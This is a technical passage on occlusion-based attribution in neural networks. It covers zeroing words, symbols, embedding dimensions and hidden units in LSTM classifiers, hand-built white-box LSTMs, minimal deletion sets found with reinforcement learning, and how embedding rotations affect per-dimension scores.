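The approximation is only good for short stretches, because its error was about 10 per cent for a single step and grew over more steps. A fully linearized LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also suspect that a mechanism they did not identify handles phrases such as "not bad", in which one word changes the effect of another. The comparison with neutral words is therefore more reliable for a word like "brilliant" than for one like "not".

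LSTMs trained for other purposes may respond differently. Laurent and von Brecht ran an LSTM trained to predict the next word of newspaper text on zeros, from two starting states that differed by less than one part in a million. The two runs stayed close at first and then drifted far apart, which is characteristic of chaos. *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?* (Vakilipourtakalou and Mou, 2020) found no chaotic behaviour in LSTMs under the more realistic conditions of text generation. The disagreement matters little for one zeroed word, but zeroing a long passage leaves the LSTM running without input for many steps. Laurent and von Brecht also found that when the input was real words, even very different starting states converged after about 70 steps, so the effect of an early word can disappear entirely.

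Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from each test sentence of the treebank, either by deleting them or by zeroing their embeddings, and measured the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM. The two methods gave similar results. The extra decay evidently had little effect on this model's overall accuracy, though an average over many sentences can hide differences in the scores of individual words.

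### Four operations called zeroing

Papers and code use "zeroing" or "erasing" for at least four different operations. The table shows what each does to the stored value of 1.0 from the earlier example.

| Operation | What the LSTM receives at that position | Stored value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | A vector of zeros | 0.73 |
| Token number 0 | The embedding of that token, usually a padding token | 0.73 if that embedding is all zeros, otherwise it depends on the embedding |
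| Skipped time step | Nothing | 1.0 |
| Zeroed attention mask | The original word | The same as in the original run |

Setting a word's embedding to zero is easy to confuse with replacing the word with token number 0, because a program represents each word by a number before it looks up the embedding. Token number 0 is often the padding token, which programmers add to short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. Its embedding isn't necessarily zero. In the PyTorch library, every row of a new embedding table starts with random numbers unless the programmer specifies which token is the padding, in which case that token's row starts at zero.

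Kim and colleagues describe the standard method as replacing a token with "a predefined value, i.e., zero". In their opening example, however, they replace it with the padding token, which is number 0 in the tokenizer they use. Someone who reimplemented the method with a vector of zeros could get different scores from the same classifier.

Skipping a time step means carrying the hidden state and memory past that position unchanged. For an ordinary LSTM that predicts from the final state, this is equivalent to deleting the word. Keras, another programming library, has a setting that makes LSTMs skip every position holding token number 0. With this setting on, replacing a word with token 0 amounts to deleting it.

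The attention mask applies to models with an attention layer, which takes a weighted average of the hidden states at all positions. One of Kim and colleagues' treebank classifiers is a bidirectional LSTM with such a layer. Setting the mask to zero for "smartest" removes its hidden state from the average. But the LSTM has already processed the word, so the hidden states at "bonehead" and "comedy" still carry information about it. In a transformer, the same mask has a much stronger effect because the other positions can get information about the word only through attention.

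Li and colleagues sometimes seem to use "erase" to mean "delete", which adds to the confusion. When they search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes a classifier's decision, they describe the new input as the words that remain, which doesn't fit a sequence with zeros in place of the removed words.

### LSTMs with weights set by hand

With a trained network, it is hard to tell whether a surprising occlusion score reflects the network or the method. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by choosing every weight of four LSTMs by hand, so their internal workings are fully known. The LSTMs solve simple tasks on strings of symbols without error. Hao applied occlusion and four other attribution methods to them, using the logit difference as the occlusion score. Each symbol is input as a vector with a single 1 that identifies it,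 so occluding the symbol changes that 1 to a 0.

The tasks are:

- **Counting:** decide whether a string of a's and b's has more a's than b's. The answer is "true" for aaab and "false" for ab.
- **Subsequences:** decide whether a string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, in that order but possibly with other symbols in between. The answer is "true" for acb and "false" for aaa.
- **Brackets:** given the beginning of a string of round and square brackets, name the closing bracket that must come next, if any are still open.

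Hao built one network for counting, one for brackets and two for subsequences. The two subsequence networks give the same answer for every string but compute it differently, so comparing their occlusion scores shows how much those scores depend on a network's internal design.

#### Counters

The counting network has one unit of memory. It adds a fixed amount for each *a* and subtracts the same amount for each *b*. Its forget gate is practically 1, and its candidate is 0 when the input is zero, so zeroing a symbol leaves the count unchanged and is equivalent to deleting it.

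For the string aaabb, the published weights give a logit for "true" of 0.43. Zeroing an a lowers it to 0, and zeroing a b raises it to 0.73, so each a scores 0.43 and each b scores −0.30. The signs are correct. Hao expected roughly equal sizes, but the tanh function flattens at higher counts, so occlusion gives smaller scores to the rarer symbol. With "false" as the target class, every score is 0 because the logit for "false" is constant. The probability difference would not be 0, because it depends on both logits.

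The first subsequence network similarly uses seven counters. Four count the a's, b's, c's and d's seen so far, and the other three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a subsequence. Its forget gates are also practically 1, and it adds nothing to the counters when the input is zero, so zeroing a letter is equivalent to deleting it.

Even so, occlusion misses relevant symbols. In aacb, the answer depends on the b and on having at least one a before it. Hao reports that each a scores 0, because when one is zeroed out, the other still forms ab with the b. Repeated symbols don't always score 0. In abb, the scores calculated from the weights are about 0.30 for each b and about 0.83 for the a, because the network counts every b that completes a subsequence but only tracks whether an a came first.

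#### The automaton

The second subsequence network imitates a finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves to a new state at each symbol. The network's hidden state records the automaton's current state and the last symbol. The forget gate is practically 0, so the network clears its memory at every step and rebuilds it from the previous hidden state and the new symbol.

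When the input is a zero vector, the candidate is 0 and the old memory is gone, so the hidden state becomes a vector of zeros. The same vector represents the start of a string, so the network treats the next symbol as the first one. Zeroing a symbol therefore also erases everything before it from the network's memory. According to Hao, a symbol gets a non-zero score only when the network classifies the suffix after it differently from the whole string.

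The string aacb makes the difference between the two networks visible:

| Symbol | Part of a subsequence? | Score in the counter network | Suffix after the symbol | Score in the automaton network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First a | Yes | 0 | acb (true) | 0 |
| Second a | Yes | 0 | cb (false) | Positive |
| c | No | 0 | b (false) | Positive |
| b | Yes | Positive | Empty | Positive |

The scores are for the class "true". In the automaton network, the c scores as high as the b although it is irrelevant to the answer. Deleting the c would leave aab, which still contains ab, so the c would score 0.

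The last symbol is a small exception to Hao's rule. Zeroing it leaves the hidden state at zero, which makes both logits 0, so the symbol gets a positive score for the predicted class even when that class is "false".

Occlusion accurately measures how the automaton network responds to a zero vector. It is a mistake to read this response as the effect of removing one symbol, because the zero vector makes the network lose the whole string up to that point. Trained sentiment LSTMs are probably closer to the counter networks, since Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe them as mainly counting positive and negative words. But a researcher usually can't tell from the scores alone which kind of network produced them.

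#### The stack

The bracket network does write something at a zeroed position. It keeps open brackets in a stack, a list in which it adds and removes items only at the top. At a zero input, its biases clear the top item and keep the input gate for the top of the stack open. The candidate then copies the item below into the top spot, much as it would after a closing bracket.

In the string "[(", the next closing bracket should be round. Deleting the round bracket would leave the square one open, so the answer would change to a square closing bracket. But zeroing the round bracket makes the network remove the square one from its stack and predict that no brackets are open. Hao found that occlusion sometimes highlighted the bracket that determined the answer, but other times missed it or highlighted a different one.

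#### The other methods and the ablation test

The other four methods had different problems. Saliency, which uses the gradient alone, gave every symbol in the counting task a score of 0 because the gradients for a and b cancelled. Gradient times input and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from a zero input to the real one, matched Hao's expectations for counting. All three gradient methods gave only zeros for the bracket network because its functions are so flat at their extremes that tiny input changes have no effect.

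Layer-wise relevance propagation identified the correct bracket. In the counting task, however, it gave only zeros to the beginning of a string when that part had equal numbers of a's and b's. Hao traced this to gates very close to 1, which let the count return almost exactly to 0. As Hao moved the gates closer to 1, the share of 1,000 test strings with this fault rose from 0.2 to 99.8 per cent. Integrated gradients was also sensitive to tiny differences, producing visibly different scores for three subsequence networks whose counting steps differed by less than 0.001.

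To compare the methods numerically, Hao used an ablation test on the two subsequence networks. Starting from a string with the answer "true", Hao deleted the symbol with the highest score, recomputed the scores, and continued until none of the four subsequences remained. A good method should need few deletions. The figures are the average share of the string deleted, over 100 random strings:

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
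|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Any string of these symbols is a valid input, so the deletions never produced broken text, which complicates such tests on real sentences. In the counter network, integrated gradients came closest to the best possible result, while occlusion did about as well as gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation. Occlusion probably did worse than integrated gradients partly because it gave interchangeable a's scores of zero.

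In the automaton network, only occlusion did much better than a random order. Saliency, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation gave non-zero scores only to the last symbol. Occlusion gave them to the symbols from the last one that begins a subsequence through the end of the string. These include symbols that have to be deleted in the test, but also irrelevant ones, such as the c in aacb. A method can therefore do comparatively well on this test even if it gives non-zero scores to irrelevant symbols.

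## Zeroing words in LSTM sentiment models

Li and colleagues zeroed words in three networks: a plain recurrent network (which has no gates or memory cell), a one-directional LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM. All three were trained on phrases and full sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank to choose among five sentiment classes. Their accuracy on full test sentences was 45.3, 50.1 and 52.6 per cent, respectively. The bidirectional LSTM's accuracy was high for its time, above the 49.1 per cent that Tai and colleagues had reported for the same kind of network, but the network still mislabelled nearly half the sentences.

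To score a word, Li and colleagues erased it from every test example that contained it and averaged the relative changes in $S$, the negative log-probability of the correct label. These are some of the averages:

| Word | Plain network | One-directional LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 3.3 | 32 | 104 |
| dreadful | 6.2 | 32 | 44 |
| greatest | 0.742 | 5.593 | 9.463 |
| worst | 0.967 | 4.698 | 7.739 |
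| hated | 4.338 | 3.512 | 6.557 |
| disaster | 0.021 | 3.362 | 3.728 |
| love | 0.999 | 1.786 | 1.678 |

The highest-scoring words in all three networks mostly express strong praise or contempt, such as "flawless" and "pathetic", so the method at least finds words that should matter for sentiment.

For a single sentence, a relative score converts easily into probabilities. If a word's score is $R$, zeroing it raises the original probability of the correct label to the power $1+R$:

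$$P_c(x_{[t=0]}) = P_c(x)^{\,1+R}$$

Suppose every network gives a sentence's correct label a probability of 80 per cent, and "greatest" has its average score in each network. Zeroing the word would lower that probability to 68 per cent in the plain network, 23 per cent in the one-directional LSTM and 10 per cent in the bidirectional LSTM.

### Sensitivity and confidence

Li and colleagues conclude that the bidirectional LSTM is the most sensitive to sentiment words and the plain network the least. They suggest that gates make LSTMs better at focusing on such words. Most scores in their table fit this order, although "hated" scores higher in the plain network than in the one-directional LSTM.

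But relative scores also rise with confidence, so part of the gap may not reflect sensitivity. Accuracy rose in the same order as the scores, and a more accurate network will usually give the correct label a higher probability. Suppose the bidirectional LSTM initially gave the correct label a probability of 99 per cent and the plain network gave it 50. Zeroing "greatest" would then produce the published scores of 9.463 for the LSTM and 0.742 for the plain network if it lowered those probabilities by 9 and 20 percentage points respectively.

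Confidence alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap for "greatest". In a single sentence, a relative score of $R$ requires the log-odds to fall by at least $\log(1+R)$, however confident the network was, so a score of 9.463 requires a fall of at least 2.35. The plain network could score 0.742 with an equally large fall only if it initially gave the correct label a probability of about 4 per cent. That can happen in a sentence the network gets badly wrong, but it is unlikely to be typical.

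Averaging makes the comparison less certain, because one sentence can account for most of a word's average score. Suppose "masterpiece" occurs in ten test sentences and scores zero in nine of them. In the tenth, zeroing it lowers the probability of the correct label from 99.99 to 90 per cent, which gives a score of about 1,053. The average would be about 105, close to the published 104, even though the predicted label wouldn't change in any sentence. Li and colleagues' tables don't show how many sentences each average covers, and some high-ranking words, such as "stillborn" and "punch-drunk", can't be common in 2,210 test sentences.

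A better comparison would use log-odds differences on sentences that all three networks classify correctly, and compare the networks at similar levels of original confidence. It would also divide the change caused by zeroing each sentiment word by the average change for neutral words in the same sentence. Larger logits make a network respond more strongly to every word, including "of" and "the", whereas better focus on sentiment words should increase this ratio. The comparison would also need several trained copies of each network, because Li and colleagues report only one of each and two copies of the same design can differ by chance.

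Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) argue in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* that a network's probabilities are an unreliable guide to its uncertainty, so they replaced the probability with a measure called conformity. For each text, they found the training examples with the most similar internal representations and calculated what share of them belonged to the predicted class. A word's score was the fall in conformity when they removed the word. They tested this with a bidirectional LSTM on the treebank, where the average sentence had about 20 words. About 3.7 words per sentence received a noticeable score, compared with 5.8 when they used the probability.

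Wallace and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant so that the network's confidence better matches its accuracy. It didn't improve the explanations. This is unsurprising for a two-class classifier, because dividing every log-odds difference by the same constant doesn't change how the words rank in importance. Scaling could still help in comparing networks, since each would have its own constant.

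Redundancy is another possible reason for the plain network's low scores. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, describe two toy models with four inputs, each equal to 1 when a feature is present:

$$f_{\text{or}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_{\text{and}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \land x_4)$$

The symbol $\lor$ means either input is enough, and $\land$ means both are necessary. With all four inputs present, both models output 1. Zeroing $x_1$ leaves the first model at 1 but lowers the second to 0.3, even though $x_1$ and $x_2$ together account for 70 per cent of the output in each. Similarly, "greatest" might score low in the plain network because another word of praise in the review is enough for the prediction. Zeroing all of a review's sentiment words together would test this.

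Edin and colleagues use these models to criticize a different practice, comparing explanation ratings across models. Researchers calculate these ratings by removing the top-ranked words and measuring how much the output changes. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that made such comparisons, even though the highest and lowest possible ratings vary from model to model. They propose rescaling each rating between its model's lowest and highest possible values.

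Earlier work gives some support to the explanation in terms of gates. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, used gradient saliency to compare the same three kinds of network. For "I hate the movie", the LSTMs concentrated more on "hate" than the plain network did, and they too pointed to the gates as the explanation. But saliency was misleading for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The plain network's saliency was high only in the second clause, yet the network classified that clause alone as positive and the whole sentence as very negative, so it must have used the first clause.

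Recurrent networks can respond to sentiment words without gates. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that plain recurrent networks solved sentiment classification in much the same way as LSTMs, by adding up positive and negative words. On the two-class treebank task, their plain network was 78.1 per cent accurate, their LSTM 80.1 per cent, and a model that ignored word order 79.7 per cent.

The analysis by Maheswaranathan and colleagues also offers a way to measure a network's sensitivity separately from its confidence. They calculated how far each word pushes the hidden state along the direction in which the network stores sentiment. Multiplying that push by the output weights would express it in logits, which researchers could compare between a plain network and an LSTM. Maheswaranathan and colleagues didn't test which kind of network responds most strongly.

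### Words that make the prediction worse

Li and colleagues also list the sentences in which zeroing a word most improved the prediction, which gives the most negative scores, and use them to look for patterns in the networks' mistakes. These examples come from the bidirectional LSTM:

| How the review uses the word | Review | Zeroed word | Correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To describe the film's content, without judging it | The film "evokes shame among all who are party to it" | shame | Positive | −0.84 |
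| With its usual sentiment reversed | "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" | bonehead | Very positive | −0.82 |
| For something that isn't the case | "i should be enjoying this" | enjoying | Negative | −0.81 |
| Ironically | Low expectations are "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" | best | Negative | −0.80 |
| In a concession | "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" | revelatory | Negative | −0.90 |

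Li and colleagues group the third and fourth examples together. Linguists call the third an irrealis use, because "should" signals that the reviewer is not enjoying the film. In the fourth, a concession, the reviewer grants the film one virtue, and the network has to give "flat" more weight than "revelatory".

A word can have a negative score even when the network classified the sentence correctly. A score of −0.90 could mean that zeroing the word raised the probability of the correct label from 1 to 63 per cent, which would probably correct an error. It could also mean a rise from 90 to 99 per cent, in which case the network was already right. The lists don't include the original probabilities or the predicted labels. For error analysis, it would be safer to look only at misclassified sentences and check whether zeroing the word produces the correct label.

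In "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners", zeroing "captivating" improved the prediction in all three networks, although the word is sincere praise. The likely reason is that the networks choose among five classes. The correct label is "positive", and "captivating" may have pushed them towards "very positive". Zeroing "entertaining" and "fascinating" also improved predictions for positive reviews. With only two classes, zeroing any of these words would probably make the prediction worse.

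Another method gave a similar result for at least one of the sentences. The correct label for "a worthy entry into a very difficult genre" is "very positive", and the bidirectional LSTM's score for "difficult" was −0.72. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to the same sentence, using a bidirectional LSTM that Li's group had released with the earlier saliency work, and also found that "difficult" counted against "very positive". The two methods work very differently, so their agreement suggests that these networks do treat the word as criticism. Arras, Montavon and colleagues caution that an explanation can only be as good as the classifier, and theirs classified 46.3 per cent of the test sentences correctly.

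Researchers disagree about whether such a score reveals a fault in the classifier or in the explanation. Wallace and colleagues took positive reviews containing "great", replaced that word with a similar one such as "wonderful", and put "terribly" in front. In the resulting 66 examples, "terribly" strengthens the praise, but scores based on the probability nearly always ranked it among the most negative words. Its average rank was 1.68 with these scores and 7.9 with conformity, where 1 is the most negative. They conclude that the usual scores reflect a word's typical sentiment too much and its context too little.

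Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, make almost the opposite complaint. In "used to be my favorite", the zeroing method and several others rate "favorite" as negative or neutral, but Murdoch and colleagues think a good method should rate it as positive. They judge the score by the word's meaning on its own, while Wallace and colleagues judge it by the word's meaning in the sentence. An occlusion score measures neither meaning, only how the prediction changes when the word is removed. If removing "terribly" raises the probability of "positive", the word was holding that probability down, and the fault is probably the classifier's, unless the rise comes from the unusual input that the removal creates.

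Murdoch and colleagues also note that Li and colleagues supported their method only with anecdotes. Numerical tests of zeroing on the treebank came later.

### The fewest words that change the label

Scores for single words can miss redundant evidence, so Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the classifier's label. Martens and Provost had already defined an explanation this way in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*. In one of their examples, the classifier no longer labels a web page as adult content once they remove "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" makes sense here because such sites often greet visitors with a request to confirm their age. Their classifiers used word counts, so removing a word only meant setting its count to zero.

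Let $e$ be the text, $D$ the set of removed words, $|D|$ their number, and $L$ the label that the classifier gives. The problem is

$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{e-D} \neq L_e$$

A review of 120 words has about $10^{36}$ possible sets, far too many to try. Li and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They trained a second model, the policy, to go through the text and decide whether to remove each word. At every word the policy receives the classifier's internal representation and outputs a probability of removal. Write $z_t = 1$ if it removes the $t$-th word and $z_t = 0$ if it keeps it. The classifier then labels the remaining words, and the reward is

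$$R(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\,\mathbf{1}(L_{e-D} \neq L_e) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{s} \sum_{t \in s} |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. Before the penalty, changing the label by removing four words gives a reward of 0.25, and removing ten words gives only 0.1. The penalty is $\gamma$ times the number of switches between keeping and removing words within each sentence $s$, summed over the review. Removing three neighbouring words from the middle of a sentence adds $2\gamma$ to the penalty, while removing three scattered words can add $6\gamma$. The policy therefore tends to remove whole phrases, even if a few scattered words would have been enough to change the label.

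The policy learns through a technique called REINFORCE. It tries a random set of removals, drawn from its current probabilities, and compares the reward with the amount $b(e)$ that another network predicted for that review. The update follows

$$\nabla J \approx \big(R(e) - b(e)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(z_{1:N})$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $N$ the number of words, and $\pi(z_{1:N})$ the probability that the policy gave to this set of decisions. A better reward than predicted makes the same decisions more likely next time, and a worse one makes them less likely. The classifier itself doesn't change.

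Li and colleagues tested the method on hotel reviews. They collected about 870,000 from TripAdvisor, averaging 120 words, in which guests had rated aspects of the hotel from 1 to 5. They used four aspects: value, rooms, service and location. Guests who like one aspect tend to like the others, so for each aspect they selected the 50,000 reviews whose rating differed most from the average of the other ratings. It is easier to see whether a classifier has found the passage about location, for example, when the guest loved the location and hated everything else.

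Li and colleagues compared a bidirectional LSTM with a memory network, which uses attention over both words and sentences. They report that changing the LSTM's label took more removals than changing the memory network's, and that the policy sometimes deleted passages about other aspects or the hotel in general. With the memory network, the removed phrases matched the aspect better. The researchers take this as evidence that the memory network is the better model.

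The paper shows only four reviews as evidence, the same ones for both classifiers. It doesn't report how often the policy changed a label or how many words it removed on average. It is also unclear whether the untidy results come from the LSTM itself or from the policy, since the LSTM's representations may have been harder for the policy to use. The objective also ignores the size of a change, so lowering a rating from 4 to 3 counts as much as lowering it from 4 to 1.

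Both classifiers were also weak, as these accuracies in per cent show:

| | Service | Location | Rooms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 37.5 | 51.4 | 29.8 | 30.5 |
| Memory network | 43.2 | 54.0 | 39.4 | 38.0 |
| Support vector machine with word pairs | 43.2 | 53.1 | 41.1 | 46.1 |

The support vector machine, an older and simpler classifier, did much better than the LSTM. The LSTM predicted the rating for rooms correctly less than a third of the time, and it may well have been relying on remarks about the staff. If so, deleting those remarks correctly explained a poor classifier, even though the explanation looks worse to a reader.

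The sets that the policy finds may also be far from the smallest. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) tested REINFORCE on the related problem of removing as many words as possible while keeping a classifier's output nearly the same. They used treebank sentences of up to 25 words, which are short enough to search exhaustively and several times shorter than the hotel reviews. REINFORCE found an optimal solution for only 9 per cent of the sentences, although its choices overlapped substantially with the optimal ones.

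Even the smallest set of words whose removal changes the prediction can mislead readers about what the classifier does. De Cao and colleagues trained a network to decide whether a sequence contains more of one digit than of another, for example more 8s than 1s. For 8, 8, 8, 1 the answer is yes, and removing any two of the 8s changes it to no. Three pairs therefore tie for the smallest set, and reporting only one would suggest that the remaining 8 didn't matter, although the network has to count all three 8s.

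Removing many words also leaves fragments that no one would write, and a classifier's predictions on them can be strange. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes the reverse procedure, which removes the least important words as long as the label stays the same. In one example, a network classified the relation between two sentences. When only "dancing" was left of one sentence, the network still predicted "contradiction", and its confidence had fallen only from 0.98 to 0.71. If a label can stay the same after nearly all the evidence is removed, it might also change for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the removed words.

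Work on current language models still makes minimal changes to the text, but often by rewriting it instead of cutting words. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) has a language model make the smallest edit that changes its own classification, and tests whether this helps it name the words that mattered most. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses GPT-4o to reverse the sentiment of reviews with minimal edits, producing training data for smaller models. The example in its prompt changes "I love this movie" to "I dislike this movie". The edited sentence reads normally, but the label could have changed because "love" was removed, because "dislike" was added, or both.

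## Zeroing single embedding dimensions

Occlusion also works on pieces smaller than a word. Each position in an embedding is one dimension, or coordinate. Li and colleagues set a single dimension to 0 in every input, left the other numbers alone, and ran the trained network on the dataset again. With the terms in the corrected order, the score of dimension $d$ is

$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e, \neg d) - S(e)}{S(e)}$$

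where $E$ is the set of examples, $S(e)$ is again the negative log-probability of the correct label, and $S(e, \neg d)$ is its value with the dimension zeroed.

This score describes a network's behaviour over a whole dataset and doesn't explain any single prediction. If zeroing a dimension raises $S$ by half in one example and lowers it by half in another, the average is 0, although both predictions depend on the dimension. To explain the prediction for one sentence, a researcher would skip the averaging and could zero the dimension in one word at a time. A 20-word sentence with 50-dimensional embeddings has 1,000 word-dimension pairs. Computing the global scores takes only 51 runs over the dataset, one for the original and one for each dimension.

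### GloVe dimension 31

Li and colleagues used 50-dimensional embeddings from word2vec and GloVe, two methods that learn word vectors from large amounts of unlabelled text. They trained a separate network for each of eight tasks. Three tasks label words in context by part of speech, type of name (such as person or place), or the short phrase the word belongs to (chunking). These networks took a window of five neighbouring embeddings as input. The other five tasks use one word alone and predict its prefix, suffix, sentiment, length in characters or frequency. Each network was feedforward rather than an LSTM, with an embedding layer, two layers of 50 hidden units with the tanh function, and an output layer.

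With word2vec, some tasks shared their most important dimensions. For example, dimension 34 mattered for both part-of-speech tagging and chunking. With GloVe, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant instead. The importance spread over most of the remaining dimensions only after they removed both. The table gives the results on test data for six of the tasks. The last column is the mean squared error in predicting the logarithm of a word's frequency, so lower is better there.

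| GloVe network | Part of speech | Names | Chunking | Prefix | Suffix | Frequency (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 0.912 | 0.954 | 0.921 | 0.334 | 0.208 | 0.349 |
| Without 31 | 0.915 | 0.954 | 0.921 | 0.336 | 0.207 | 0.355 |
| Without 31 and 26 | 0.914 | 0.959 | 0.923 | 0.339 | 0.209 | 0.413 |
| All dimensions, with dropout | 0.857 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 0.317 | 0.239 | 0.861 |

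Li and colleagues write that performance doesn't drop when they remove the two dimensions and retrain. This is true for the classification tasks in the table, but the error in predicting word frequency rose by 18 per cent. The two dimensions seem to encode word frequency, which correlates with the size of dimension 31 with an $R^2$ of 0.55 and with the size of dimension 26 with an $R^2$ of 0.27. Li and colleagues found no such dimensions in word2vec, presumably because its training procedure skips many occurrences of common words. The error in predicting frequency with word2vec was 1.059, about three times the error with GloVe.

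Zeroing a dimension in a trained network measures whether that network depends on it, so a high score doesn't mean that the dimension holds information found nowhere else. Testing whether the task requires the dimension involves removing it and training again. The original part-of-speech network depended heavily on dimension 31, yet a new network did just as well without it, so the useful information must also have been available in other dimensions. Even the frequency error rose only from 0.349 to 0.355 without dimension 31.

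Newer embeddings, which represent whole texts, can also be very redundant. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a finding by Takeshita and colleagues that randomly removing up to half the dimensions does little harm to retrieval and classification. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), two models lost little classification performance when their embeddings were reduced to 8 dimensions, but an older model, E5-large, lost about 13 points at 128 dimensions.

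Dropout made the scores more even. It sets randomly chosen numbers to zero at each training step, here with a probability of 0.2, so that a network can't depend on any one of them. Dimensions 31 and 26 then stood out only for predicting frequency, but part-of-speech accuracy fell to 0.857. Dropout also makes zeros a normal part of the input, which could lower the scores by itself.

### Hidden units

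Li and colleagues zeroed hidden units in the same way. In the part-of-speech network, the scores were lower and more even in the higher layers than in the input layer. Li and colleagues conclude that the network relies on a few input dimensions and then spreads the information over many units, so zeroing any one unit affects the prediction less.

Low scores for single units don't show that a task needs many of them. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used the hidden units of larger networks as input to part-of-speech classifiers. Accuracy was 96.45 per cent with all 3,072 units of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, and 96.07 per cent with a selected 368.

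Current language models have a counterpart to GloVe's dimension 31. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined last-layer dimensions that take extreme values for most inputs. Eight models each had between 4 and 38 of these, out of several thousand dimensions. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, zeroing 38 of them lowered next-word prediction accuracy from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

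In five of the eight models, the outlier dimensions raised the logits of common tokens such as "the" regardless of context, and the other dimensions had to outweigh this effect when a rarer word was appropriate. Zeroing the outliers in a Gemma model had little effect. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti et al., 2022) had already linked outlier dimensions in the older models BERT and RoBERTa to word frequency.

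### Rotating the embeddings

A dimension's score depends on the coordinate system as well as on the classifier's behaviour. This follows from a short derivation. Suppose the first layer multiplies an embedding $x$ by a matrix $A$ and adds a bias $b$. Let $Q$ be a rotation matrix, so that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. Now replace every embedding $x$ with $Qx$, and replace $A$ with $AQ^\top$:

$$(AQ^\top)(Qx) + b = Ax + b$$

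The rest of the network receives the same numbers as before, so every prediction stays the same. In an LSTM, counter-rotating the four matrices $U_i$, $U_f$, $U_o$ and $U_g$ has the same effect.

Rotating the embeddings and weights together can change the scores of single dimensions even though the logit stays the same. Suppose a word has the embedding (2, 2) and both weights are 1, so the logit is 4. Zeroing either dimension lowers the logit to 2, so each dimension scores 2. A 45-degree rotation turns the embedding into (2.83, 0) and the weights into (1.41, 0). The logit is still 4, but the first dimension now scores 4 and the second scores 0. Zeroing the whole word gives a score of 4 in both versions, because rotating a zero vector gives a zero vector.

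Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves the same invariance for linear models that use category embeddings, and advises against interpreting individual coordinate values. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, notes that even if a dimension's meaning is identified, it may disappear when the embeddings are retrained from a new random start.

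Engineers now use such rotations to compress language models. Numbers of very different sizes are hard to store with few bits, so the method in *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a model's hidden states and builds the reverse rotation into its weights. This removes the outliers and, before any rounding, leaves the model's output unchanged. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports that at the inputs to Llama-3.2-3B's attention layers, the largest number in a hidden vector averaged 12 times the vector's root-mean-square value before rotation and 3.7 times afterwards. A search for dominant dimensions could therefore give quite different results for two versions of one model that produce the same text.

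GloVe's dimension 31 could still be meaningful despite the derivation. Frequency information is concentrated in two of the 50 dimensions, but a random rotation would usually have spread it over all of them. This suggests that something in GloVe's training favoured those axes. The argument is also weaker for the hidden units in Li and colleagues' networks, because tanh acts on each unit separately. Rotating its outputs would require an extra step in the network, whereas an embedding table can store rotated vectors directly.

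One way around the problem is to remove a direction instead of a coordinate. If $u$ is a vector of length 1, then

$$x - (u \cdot x)\,u$$

is the embedding without its component along $u$. Zeroing a dimension is the special case in which $u$ lies along an axis. A researcher interested in frequency could choose the $u$ that best predicts it across the vocabulary. That direction rotates together with the embeddings, so its score stays the same.

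### Zero and the average value

Zero is not a neutral value for every coordinate. In the public 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, dimension 31 is 3.87 for "of". UMass' *Word embedding demo* (2021) shows values of 3.05 for "themselves", 0.74 for "mustard" and −0.23 for "ketchup". The common words have the higher values, so setting the dimension to 0 gives every word a value typical of a fairly rare one. Some of the damage that Li and colleagues measured may have come from giving common words the frequency signal of rare ones, rather than from removing the signal.

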